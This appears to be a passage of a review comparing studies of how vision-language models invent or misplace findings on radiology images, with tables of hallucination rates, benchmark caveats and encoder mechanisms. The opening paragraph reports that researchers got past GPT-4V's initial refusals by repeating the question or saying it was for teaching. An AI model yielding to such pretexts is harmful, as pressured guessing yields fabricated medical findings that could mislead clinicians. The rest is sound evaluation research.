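GPT-4V at first refused to answer in 116 of the 412 conversations, including 89 in which it had only the image. The researchers repeated the question, or said it was for teaching, until they got a diagnosis. A model pressed this way is likely to guess, so the test itself may have caused some of the fabrications.

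The follow-up study, *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026), used 60 radiographs, 60 CT slices and 60 MRI slices. The first study used the same mix plus angiograms, and the follow-up describes its images as previously validated, so the two studies probably share many images. The team tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0, the search service Perplexity AI, Google Vision AI, the open model LLaVA-1.6 and its biomedical version, LLaVA-Med. They ran the tests between December 2024 and March 2025, so the results are older than the January 2026 publication date suggests.

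Each model read every image with and without clinical information, which produced 2,520 replies. Two radiologists marked a reply as hallucinated if it contained at least one fabricated finding or named the wrong type of scan or body region, and 74.4% of replies met that definition. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate (51.7%) and Perplexity AI the highest (82.8%). The rate was higher for MRI (78.3%) than for radiographs (73.9%) or CT (71.7%). Only 4.6% of replies named the wrong scan type or region, so nearly all the hallucinated replies contained fabricated findings.

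Von der Stück and colleagues give the hallucination rate without clinical information as 83.5% (1,026 of 1,260), but 1,026 of 1,260 is 81.4%, which is also their figure for fabrications alone. Perhaps the 83.5% includes replies whose only error was a wrong scan type or region, while the 1,026 covers only fabrications. In that case the overall rate would be about 75.4%, so the error hardly matters.

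The rates are so high partly because of how the models were tested. They had to name a diagnosis from one image, and without clinical information they were right only 10.6% of the time. When a model names the wrong diagnosis, the finding it cites as support will often be absent from the image. The fabrication rate in this study is therefore close to a measure of how often the models misdiagnosed, and a model asked only to describe the image might do better or worse.

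### When the model knows the patient's complaint

Giving the models clinical information reduced fabrications in both studies. GPT-4V's fabrications fell from 142 to 116 over the 206 images. For the seven later models, the share of replies with a fabrication fell from 81.4% to 67.4%, and diagnostic accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%.

This improvement may have come from guessing the disease from the patient's complaint rather than from seeing the images better. In the larger study, correct diagnoses rose by 168 and replies with a fabrication fell by 177. A complaint often points to a disease, and a model that guesses the disease correctly will usually go on to cite a finding that really is in the image. Von der Stück and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that models often justified a diagnosis by the symptoms or the patient's age, without mentioning any specific feature of the image.

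Huppertz and colleagues took 47 images that GPT-4V had misread at first but diagnosed correctly once it was told the patient's complaint. For each one, they then showed it a normal image of the same kind with the same complaint. GPT-4V recognised the normal image as normal in only 4 of the 47 cases. The failure rate would probably be lower in an unselected group, because the complaint had already changed the model's answer in all of these cases. But the result still gives reason to doubt that clinical information would reduce fabrications in patients who turn out to have nothing wrong.

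The information did greatly reduce one kind of error. GPT-4V named the wrong type of scan or body region 56 times without it and 9 times with it. This is expected, because the longer prompt stated the type of scan and the complaint often indicated the body region.

### Chest films, normal and abnormal

*HalluCXR* (May 2026) is much larger and relies mostly on software for grading. Haoyu Wang and Zitong Li of King's College London took 856 frontal chest films from a public hospital collection, of which 153 were normal, 212 had one abnormal finding, 241 had two or three, and 250 had four or more. They asked six models three questions about each film, for 15,408 replies in total. The models had to describe all findings, say whether a particular finding was present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image).

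A keyword program searched all the replies for 12 kinds of abnormality and compared the results with labels taken from the original radiology reports. An AI judge, Gemini, then read the full replies of five models to find subtler errors, such as wrong locations and faulty reasoning. Wang and Li used the sixth model, GPT-5.1, to check Gemini's judgments, so they scored its own replies with the keyword program only, to avoid having it grade itself. The program can detect only invented and missed abnormalities, and it found only 67.5% to 85.3% of the faulty replies that Gemini flagged. GPT-5.1's error total (5,342) is therefore not comparable with the totals for the other five models.

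The keyword results cover all six models in the same way. The table's first column of figures covers normal films and counts only invented findings. The other columns cover all 856 films and count any reply with an invented or missed finding.

| Model | Normal films, all questions | "Describe all findings" | Yes-or-no question | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
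| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |

BiomedCLIP matches an image against a fixed list of labels rather than writing text, so it has fewer ways to invent findings. For the other models, the first column probably overstates how often they would invent disease in a routine description. A third of their replies answered a request for a differential diagnosis, which encourages a model to list diseases even when the film is normal.

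The low error rates on yes-or-no questions are also misleading. The right answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so answering "yes" to every question would have produced an error rate of 21%. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had almost exactly that error rate, and when Wang and Li gave present and absent findings equal weight, both models did little or no better than chance. GPT-5.1 scored highest of the six models on that balanced measure, at 74.2%.

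*HalluCXR* counts 44,888 separate errors across all models, of which 22,560 (50.3%) are fabrications and 30.2% are omissions. The study counted only fabrications for GPT-5.1, and excluding that model lowers their share to about 47%. The total is probably too high. When Wang and Li checked 210 of the judge's verdicts against human annotations, they found that it had flagged errors in 34 of the 38 replies that the annotators considered clean. The two annotators were members of the study team with training in clinical informatics.

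The models most often invented lung opacity (29.6%), followed by pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). They most often missed a widened outline of the heart and central chest (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). The findings they invented most often are also the most common in the collection, which fits the explanation, discussed later, that models rely on expectations learned from text. The omission rates are less certain because only 18 films had a fracture and 21 had a pneumothorax.

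Wang and Li found that errors were most often severe on normal films, where 51.9% of them received the highest severity rating, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% in the three abnormal groups. As a share of all replies, however, severe errors were more common on normal films than in every abnormal group for only one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

### Models built to write chest reports

In the emergency study from Seoul, Lim and colleagues counted hallucinations separately from disease that a same-day CT did not confirm. They defined hallucinations narrowly, as information that a single front view cannot show. The table shows both measures.

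| Author of report | Hallucination, share of ratings | Lung opacity reported, none on CT (221 patients) | Pleural effusion reported, none on CT (276 patients) | Real lung opacity reported (257 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 60.7% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 29.4% | 8.0% | 77.8% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 52.5% | 25.0% | 76.7% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 10.9% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
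| MedVersa | 12.3% | 13.1% | 2.9% | 39.3% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 17.2% | 8.7% | 51.4% |

MedGemma had the second-lowest hallucination rate of the five models but by far the highest rate of false lung opacities. Lingshu had the fewest false opacities, mostly because it seldom reported any opacities. It still invented a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman whose film every reader had called normal.

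Some of MedGemma's false findings may come from its style. Its reports had a median length of 275 words, compared with 5 for the radiologists, and it tended to list possible explanations for a shadow. The program that extracted findings from each report may have counted some of these possibilities as firm claims. The 5.4% is also uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the three raters' agreement about hallucinations was 0.78 for MAIRA-2 but only 0.19 for MedGemma, according to the study's supplement.

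A false-positive rate measured at one hospital may not apply at another. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested MedGemma and CheXagent, another chest X-ray model, on three public collections. CheXagent's false-positive rate for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) was 56 percentage points higher on one American collection, MIMIC-CXR, than on another, OpenI. On the third, PadChest, MedGemma reported no finding as present in 21,862 judgments, so it invented no findings but also detected none. This failure could as easily come from how the image files were prepared as from differences between patients.

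Corbière and colleagues tested whether 10 models that write chest X-ray reports and 13 that write CT reports made fewer clinically significant errors than a standard normal report written without looking at the image. Several of the X-ray models did, but most of the CT models did not, because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones. Radiologists who checked the automatic grading on 60 studies agreed with 93.6% of the errors it had counted. But the grading still treats a real abnormality as an error if a model reports it and the original report left it out.

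### Newer general-purpose models

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*, Brin and colleagues, who ran the GPT-4V emergency study, gave GPT-5 the same 230 images and prompts and published the results in January 2026. GPT-5 identified the pathology correctly in 40% of the images, up from 35.2% for GPT-4V, but it hallucinated at least one finding in 60% of them, up from 46.8%. The hallucination rate rose most on CT, from 51.5% to 73.8%, and less on radiographs (19.6% to 26.4%) and ultrasound (60.6% to 64.9%).

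The grading seems to have changed between the GPT-4V and GPT-5 studies, which makes the apparent increase in hallucinations hard to interpret. On CT, GPT-5 got the pathology right in 30.1% of the 103 images and hallucinated in 73.8%, so at least four images must have counted as both. In the GPT-4V study, an image with the right diagnosis could not also count as a hallucination, even if the description was faulty. That study also left up to 21 region errors out of its hallucination count. GPT-5 named the region correctly almost every time, so a disease it invented on one of those images would now be counted. GPT-5 may invent more findings than GPT-4V did, but these percentages are not enough to show that. They do make it unlikely that the newer model had largely solved the problem.

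*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compares several models on difficult cases from different medical specialties. On its 679 radiology cases, the mean hallucination score was 0.098 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.124 or 0.132 for GPT-5 depending on the setting, and 0.142 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Two small open models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-4B, scored 0.203 and 0.268. The scores are averages of partial marks, so they are not the percentage of cases with an invented finding. All of these models did worse on radiology than on any of the seven other specialties listed, including dermatology and ophthalmology, which also depend heavily on images.

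*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested the most recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, but scored their descriptions of photographs instead of scans. It paired each of 40 real chest films with two artificial photographs of a patient. One showed a sign of the disease suggested by the film, and the other showed something similar but mostly harmless, such as acne in place of chickenpox. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the descriptions.

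Given only the 40 mostly harmless photographs, Claude Fable 5.1 invented a clinically significant abnormality in 25% of them, Gemini 4 Argon in 35% and GPT-6 Astra in 37.5%. When the models also saw the chest film, the rates rose to 45%, 45% and 57.5%, respectively. The increase was statistically significant for Claude and GPT-6 but not for Gemini. GPT-6 Astra correctly described one port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, from the photograph alone, but called it a bruise when it also saw a chest film suggesting an injury.

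When the photograph did show the disease, false findings in it fell for all three models when the chest film was added, from 12.5% to 2.5% for GPT-6 Astra, although the combined decrease was not statistically significant. Banerjee and colleagues designed the harmless photographs to resemble disease, so false findings should be more common in them than in ordinary photographs. The test shows that current models still invent medical findings, but it gives no rate for scans because the researchers did not grade what the models wrote about the chest films.

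### Which rates can be compared

A single model's hallucination rate can range from zero to more than half, depending on the task. ChatGPT-4o hallucinated in at least 51.7% of its replies in the Aachen study, but never in *Performance of Large Language Models in Recognizing Brain MRI Sequences*. The models in the second study only had to name the type of MRI image they were shown, a task that rarely calls for mentioning disease. The study counted a justification as a hallucination if nothing in the image or the prompt supported it. Claude 4 Opus also had no hallucinations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had five in 130 replies, including one that cited Susac syndrome, a rare disease of small blood vessels, to explain its answer.

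The table below gives the main rates, including three from the emergency studies. It gives the publication date where the test date is unknown.

| Study and model | Date | Denominator | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revolution or risk?*, GPT-4V | Tested Oct 2023 to Jan 2024 | 412 replies | Fabricated findings | 63 per 100 replies |
| Brin and colleagues, GPT-4V | Published Aug 2024 | 216 emergency images | Wrong or invented disease | 46.8% |
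| Brin and colleagues, GPT-5 | Published Jan 2026 | 230 emergency images | Any hallucinated finding | 60% |
| von der Stück and colleagues, seven models | Tested Dec 2024 to Mar 2025 | 360 replies per model | Fabrication, or wrong scan type or region | 51.7% to 82.8% |
| Tanyeri and colleagues, GPT-4o | Published 2025 | Findings reported on abdominal CT | Nothing on the slices matches | 75% |
| *Performance of Large Language Models in Recognizing Brain MRI Sequences*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published 2025 | 130 replies | Unsupported justification | 3.8% |
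| Lim and colleagues, five report writers | Published 2026 | 1,425 ratings per model | Information a front view cannot show | 0.3% to 17.4% |
| Lim and colleagues, five report writers | Published 2026 | 221 patients without lung opacity on CT | Lung opacity reported | 10.9% to 52.5% |
| *HalluCXR*, GPT-5.1 | Published May 2026 | 459 replies about normal chest films | Invented abnormality | 54.0% |
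| *HalluCXR*, Gemini 3 Flash | Published May 2026 | 459 replies about normal chest films | Invented abnormality | 89.1% |
| Fettahoğlu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Published July 2026 | 34 normal ultrasound images | Disease reported | 56% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, three models | Published Nov 2026 | 40 mostly harmless photographs per model | Significant abnormality invented | 25% to 37.5% |

The safest comparisons are between models in the same study, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on normal chest films, the seven models in Aachen, or the five report-writing models in Seoul on one measure at a time. The two Aachen studies are roughly comparable because the same department used similar images and prompts. GPT-4V and GPT-5 were tested on the same emergency images, but a change in grading makes their results harder to compare.

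The rates for GPT-5.1 on normal chest films and GPT-5.6 Sol on normal ultrasound images are almost the same, but this is a coincidence, because the tests used different scans and questions. For the same reason, comparing the table's rates by date cannot show whether models invented fewer findings in 2026 than in 2023.

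## How often models name the wrong place

Models make location errors on four scales. On the largest, a model misidentifies the body part in the image, for example by calling a pelvis a knee. It can also recognise the region but choose the wrong organ or compartment. It can name two organs correctly but get their relative position wrong, or get everything right except whether the finding is on the left or right.

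### The wrong part of the body

Body region is usually the easiest of the four, and GPT-5 almost always named it correctly on Brin's emergency images.

A model may identify the body part in an image correctly and still not find the disease. In *Evaluating diagnostic accuracy of large language models in neuroradiology cases*, Albaqshi, Ko and colleagues (2025) tested six models in July 2024 on 56 quiz cases from two medical journals. In one part of the study, the models received 130 images from these cases without clinical text and had to name the body part and locate the abnormal findings. A senior neuroradiologist graded the answers.

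| Model | Body part right | Abnormality located |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 97.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4V | 95.4% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.0 | 86.2% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.1% | 37.7% |

The denominator in both columns is images, not patients. A model could fail the question in the second column either by missing the abnormality or by seeing it and naming the wrong lobe. The rate of wrong locations is therefore lower than the 37% to 79% of images on which the models failed, but the published counts do not show by how much.

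The same models did much better at choosing a diagnosis from a list when they had the case description. Claude 3.5 was right in 43 of the 56 cases with the images and in 43 without them. A correct diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that a model can locate the disease.

### The wrong organ or compartment

*Med-StepBench* (May 2026) breaks the reading of a scan into four steps and tests each separately. It uses 12,500 whole-body PET/CT examinations of cancer patients at a Vietnamese hospital, paired with about a million true or false statements. The model judges whether each statement fits the image.

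In the first step, which covers anatomy, a model can place a real structure in the wrong region of the body or confuse tissues that look alike. In the second, which covers lesions, it can invent a lesion, mistake normal tracer uptake for disease, or assign a real lesion to the wrong organ. In the third, which covers a lesion's features, it can make up measurements, miss features, or confuse left and right or upper and lower within the correct organ. The fourth step is the diagnosis.

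The table gives F1 scores for the first three steps, tested with English statements and no added background information. F1 combines the share of false statements that the model caught with the share of its rejections that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Anatomy | Lesions | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
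| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| MedM-VL 3D | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| MedM-VL 2D | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| M3D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The scores for lesions and features are worse than they look, because a model could score well by rejecting every statement. Half of the feature statements in the dataset are false, so a model that rejected them all would score 0.67, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher. Two thirds of the lesion statements are false. If the test kept that proportion, rejecting them all would score 0.80, which is higher than any of the models scored.

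The large general-purpose models could thus detect that kidneys do not belong in an image of the neck, but were poor at checking claims about the disease. *Med-StepBench* reports one score per step, so it gives no separate rate for lesions in the wrong organ or for left-right confusion. The false feature statements it describes mostly change a lesion's size or tracer uptake. It also tests whether a model can detect an error in someone else's sentence, and a model might do better or worse at avoiding the same error in its own report.

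### Drawing a box around the finding

Researchers can test location more directly by asking a model for the coordinates of a box around an organ or lesion. They compare this box with an expert's by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The result, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by half its width, the IoU is 0.33.

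*Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), an early review, found that GPT-4V could barely locate structures or abnormalities on medical images. The researchers gave it 12 localisation tasks, such as finding the spleen on an MRI or a fracture in a hand, and collected at least four boxes for each. The mean IoU was 0.16. GPT-4V seemed to put some boxes in a default position whatever the image showed, such as placing the cerebellum at the bottom of a brain MRI. The researchers had to enter every case by hand on a chat page and called their evaluation qualitative, so the review is now mainly of historical interest.

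In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test using 418 requests such as "Locate the liver" on images from SLAKE, a public collection of radiology images and questions. For comparison, they also scored a fixed box in the centre of every image. The GPT and Gemini results are from July 2026. The last column of the table covers only requests that named a side, such as "left kidney", and counts boxes whose centre fell in the wrong half of the image.

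| Model | Mean IoU | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 | Wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 17.9% | 0 of 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.20 | 18.2% | 18 of 56 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 6.9% | 42 of 56 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 0.13 | 4.3% | 41 of 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 3.6% | 3 of 56 |
| Fixed central box | 0.10 | 2.6% | – |
| Lingshu | 0.07 | 2.6% | – |
| MedGemma | 0.05 | 0.0% | – |

The two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, did worse than the fixed box. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the fixed box, but fewer than one in five of its boxes overlapped the correct one by half. It did much better on large targets, with a mean IoU of 0.44 for the largest quarter and 0.06 for the smallest. Chen and colleagues noticed that models asked for a small lesion often drew a box around the whole organ. Such a box shows the right organ but would be little help to a doctor looking for a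 nodule.

Part of the problem is a lack of training. When Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a mixture with about 15% box-drawing examples, its mean IoU rose from 0.11 to 0.36 on images not used in training. When the same model was trained only on questions and answers, it stopped producing boxes altogether. *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), which describes a system built for anatomy, reports IoUs of 0.23 to 0.53 on three chest X-ray collections. In those tests, the system had to find the region that matched a written phrase, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on SLAKE.

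Poor boxes do not necessarily cause wrong answers. Chen and colleagues also cropped images to the correct box and asked four models 589 questions about organs and abnormalities. All four were less accurate on closed questions with the crop than with the full image, by 0.9 to 18.0 percentage points. The researchers think the crop removed surroundings that the models needed, for example to tell left from right, but they did not test that explanation separately.

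### Relative position, and why flipping the image matters

A model can often answer a question about location without using the image, because most people's organs are in the same places. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning), a benchmark designed to prevent this. The researchers built it from 4,878 cross-sections in two public collections of abdominal CT scans, using a program called TotalSegmentator to outline the organs, bones, muscles and vessels. For each cross-section, they picked two structures at random, at least 50 pixels apart, and asked a yes-or-no question such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" They determined the right answer by comparing the centres of the two outlines. Half of the answers were yes, so guessing would score 50%.

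The researchers rotated and flipped the slices at random and instructed the models to rely on the image rather than on knowledge of anatomy. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and three smaller open models, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, running each experiment three times. All four models scored about 50%.

The flipped slices can show whether the models were guessing or remembering, which that score alone cannot. A standard CT slice, like a chest film, shows the patient's right on the left of the picture, so the liver appears to the left of the stomach. Mirroring the slice puts the liver to the right of the stomach. The table shows how three kinds of model would answer the question "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?"

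| What the model does | Standard slice | Mirrored slice |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the positions off the picture | No | Yes |
| Reads the picture, then converts to the patient's left and right | Yes | No |
| Recalls textbook anatomy | Yes | Yes |

Only the model that relies on memory gives the same answer for a slice and its mirror image. Rotating the slice is a weaker test, because a careful viewer can find the spine and mentally turn the picture back. A viewer can't correct for mirroring this way, because a mirrored slice looks just like a scan of someone whose organs are reversed.

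Wolf and colleagues scored the left-right answers against both the image and textbook anatomy. GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time and the textbook 75.7%. Answers based on the slices would match the textbook only about half the time, whether "left" meant the viewer's left or the patient's. GPT-4o's 75.7% is about what we would expect if it answered half of the questions from memorized anatomy and guessed the rest. Pixtral's answers matched the textbook 57.4% of the time, Llama 3.2's 54.7% and Janus Pro's 49.3%, so there is much less sign that these models relied on memorized anatomy.

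The results by orientation also suggest that the models give the textbook answer regardless of what the picture shows. GPT-4o and Pixtral beat chance only when the flip or rotation put the patient's right on the right of the picture, where the textbook answer is correct. Wolf and colleagues describe accuracy in all other orientations as chance level. Since the overall average was about 50%, accuracy was probably a little below chance in some of them, as expected if a model keeps giving the textbook answer when the picture shows the reverse.

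In a second experiment, the researchers marked each of the two structures with a number, a letter or a coloured dot and included the markers in the question, as in "Is the left kidney (1) below the stomach (2)?" This helped a little, but no model reached 60%. When they left out the organ names and asked only whether one marker was below the other, GPT-4o scored over 85% with letters and Pixtral over 75% with dots.

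GPT-4o could have answered both versions by comparing the markers' positions alone, but its score fell by about 25 percentage points when the organ names were added. This is strong evidence that the names led it to answer from memory. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, which did poorly even with markers on a blank white image. They seem to have trouble judging positions in any picture, so their failure on CT may have nothing to do with anatomy.

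MIRP tests single slices, and its results come from models that companies have since replaced. But a similar error still occurs outside medicine. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how models read the direction of the letter E on an eye chart. When Grok and Gemini were wrong, they mostly answered "right", the direction of a normal E. Claude's usual wrong answer was "down", so models don't always default to the most familiar form.

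A model that relies on textbook anatomy is usually right, because most patients have textbook anatomy. It fails for people with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs are mirrored, and for some patients whose organs have moved after surgery or because of a tumour. MIRP imitates these cases with altered images. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) instead uses real images of unusual anatomy and also reports serious weaknesses in vision-language models.

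### The wrong side

Left-right error rates varied most in the box-drawing test. GPT-5.5 never put a box on the wrong side, although with only 56 requests its true error rate could be as high as about 6%. GPT-5.1, an earlier model from the same company, was wrong 75% of the time. Guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time, so GPT-5.1 may have recognized both kidneys but was probably making a consistent mistake about sides, such as placing the box for the patient's left kidney on the left of the picture.

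Models can do better when the task is narrow, as ChatGPT-5 did when naming the side of a collapsed lung in children.

The order of the slices can also change which side a model names. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave four models brain MRI slices from 90 patients with tumours and asked for the diagnosis and the side. They then sent the same slices in reverse order, which left every image unchanged and the tumour on the same side. The table shows how often the models switched between left and right on two types of MRI, T1 with contrast and T2.

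| Model | T1 with contrast | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 0.0% |

MedGemma's low rates are misleading, because in more than half of the cases it stopped naming a side and answered that it could not tell. GPT-5.4 mostly continued to name a side. Some of its switching was probably general instability, since it also changed sides in about 9% of cases when the researchers only swapped the order of the two possible diagnoses in the prompt, but reversing the slices had a larger effect.

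Khoramfar and colleagues measured whether the answers were stable and did not report how many were correct, but their figures imply a minimum error rate. When a model answers "left" once and "right" once for the same tumour, at least one answer is wrong. GPT-5.4 did this in 20.5% of T2 cases, so at least 10% of its answers about the side were wrong across the two orders.

The model could give a different side for the tumour when the slice order was reversed, but it identified the slices showing the tumour about equally well in both orders. Its list matched the experts' with an IoU of 0.77 for the original order and 0.79 for the reverse.

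### Why fewer studies count location errors

Fabricated findings are easier to count than wrong locations. A program can search a report for "effusion" and check whether the radiologist mentioned one, but checking the location requires a reference that records where each finding is. Of the three standard sets of medical image questions that Chen and colleagues considered, only SLAKE includes bounding boxes.

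Questions about location are also less common than questions about naming anatomy. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used keywords to sort the questions in the same three sets and found 522 on side or zone and 6,233 on naming anatomy. Most of the anatomy questions come from PathVQA, a collection of pathology images, but the two radiology sets also have about three times as many questions on anatomy (965) as on side or zone (309).

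Some of the remaining errors do not show up as location errors because of the grading rules. RadMatch does not count a finding reported in the wrong organ as a location error, and Brin's study grouped wrong locations with other faulty descriptions.

Even when researchers count location errors, these tend to make up a small share of the total. In *HalluCXR*, all errors other than fabrications and omissions, including wrong locations, make up only 19.5% of the total. This share can be small even if models often misplace the findings they detect, because a model that misses most disease has few findings to misplace.

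Suppose a set of scans contains 100 real findings. A model detects 20 of them and puts 8 of those in the wrong place. It misses the other 80 and invents 72 more. Location errors are then 8 of 160 errors, or 5%, although the model misplaced 40% of the findings it detected. In general,

share of errors that are location errors = d·m / (d·m + (1 − d) + f)

where d is the share of real findings the model detects, m is the share of those it misplaces, and f is the number of invented findings per real one. If a better model detected 90 of the 100 findings, invented only 10 and still misplaced 40% of those it detected, location errors would rise to 36 of 56, or 64%.

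The rate that matters to a doctor is m, the share of detected findings that the model puts in the wrong place. It can be calculated only from studies that first establish whether the model detected the finding. In the stroke study, GPT-5 detected every stroke but named the wrong arterial territory in 9% of them.

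## What gets lost between the image and the language model

A model can invent or misplace a finding because the evidence in the image never reached the language model, or because the language model received it and did not use it. Sharper images and better encoders would help only in the first case. Researchers can check how far the evidence got in open models by reading the internal vectors, but with GPT or Claude they can only change the input and see how the answer changes.

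### Slices, grey levels and pixels

The first loss usually comes before the model runs, when someone picks a few images out of a large study. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this lowers accuracy. In its benchmark, MedThinkVQA, the model chooses among five diagnoses for teaching cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's online collection. The 720 test cases have about eight images each. GPT-5 chose correctly in 37.4% of cases when it saw a fifth of the images and in 47.4% when it saw four fifths. Radiologists had selected these images for teaching, so leaving one out probably lowers accuracy more than leaving out a random slice.

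Exporting the image then reduces its range of greys. CT scanners commonly store each pixel as one of 4,096 values, while an ordinary 8-bit picture has 256 levels of grey. If the software spreads the full range evenly over those levels, each level covers 16 units of density, so two tissues 10 units apart can come out the same shade. The soft-tissue window described earlier has finer steps of about 1.4 units, but it loses all differences in density outside its range.

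Next, the software shrinks the picture. Suppose a chest film is 43 cm wide and shows a nodule 6 mm across. If the original image is 3,000 pixels wide, the nodule spans about 42 pixels. At 448 pixels wide, it spans about 6, less than half the width of a 14-pixel patch. About 31% of the time, the nodule falls entirely inside one patch and fills about 16% of its area. The rest of the time, the grid splits the nodule across two or more patches.

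Current models accept larger images, but many also use larger patches. The table repeats the calculation for three of these models, using the image and patch sizes given earlier. For MedGemma, each of the 256 visual tokens is assumed to cover an equal share of the image.

| Model and image width | Width of nodule | Width of patch or token | Nodule as share of that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, 448 pixels | 6 pixels | 14 pixels | 45% |
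| MedGemma, 896 pixels | 13 pixels | 56 pixels | 22% |
| Claude, 1,000 pixels | 14 pixels | 28 pixels | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,024 pixels | 14 pixels | 32 pixels | 45% |

The larger images still record the nodule's edge and texture better because more pixels cover it. But the encoder has to fit that detail into a vector that also describes nearby ribs and vessels.

Low resolution does not explain every missed finding. A pneumothorax often shows as a thin line that shrinking the image could erase, so *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* tested Qwen2.5-VL on 100 pneumothorax-positive films at both 512 and 1,024 pixels. The model detected none of the cases at either size. It also missed all 144 of the largest pneumothoraces in a second collection, where radiologists had outlined each one.

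### Why an encoder may not learn left from right

Many image encoders come from a training method called CLIP, which matches pictures with their captions. During training, an image encoder and a text encoder process a batch of pairs together. The loss for image i is

loss = −log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

where s_ij is the scaled similarity between image i and caption j, and the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The loss approaches zero when the image is much closer to its own caption than to any other.

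Training an encoder to match images with captions does little to make it record which side a finding is on, because captions that differ only in side rarely appear in the same random batch. If one caption reads "small left pleural effusion" and the others describe knees, brains and gallstones, an encoder that ignores sides can still pick the correct caption, with a loss close to zero. If the batch also contains "small right pleural effusion", the encoder gives each of the two captions a probability of one half, and the loss rises to log 2, or 0.69. On ordinary photographs, *What's left can't be right* (2023) found no sign that larger CLIP models were better at telling left from right.

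The encoder does receive each patch's location. It normally adds a position embedding, a second vector that represents the patch's place in the grid, to each patch's own vector. Without these embeddings, the encoder would treat the patches as an unordered set.

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) shows that matching images to captions can teach an encoder to tell left from right under the right conditions. Each toy image was a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, and captions for pairs read "X is on the left of Y". Small encoders learned the relation and applied it to objects that were never paired in training. In a simplified version, the position embeddings made one part of the encoder attend more to whichever object was on the right. Removing the effect of these embeddings lowered left-right accuracy to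 about 50%. The toy captions always stated the side, and the data included both orders of each pair. Radiology reports mention sides far more often than web captions do, which should help medical encoders.

Position can also get lost at the next stage. If the language model receives a 32-by-32 grid row by row, patches that sit side by side stay adjacent in the sequence, but a patch and the one directly below it end up 32 places apart. The model has to recover the layout from that order or from its own position signals. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that the image vectors are often so large that they overwhelm those signals. Scaling the vectors down improved answers to spatial questions in a synthetic test.

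### Images that an encoder confuses

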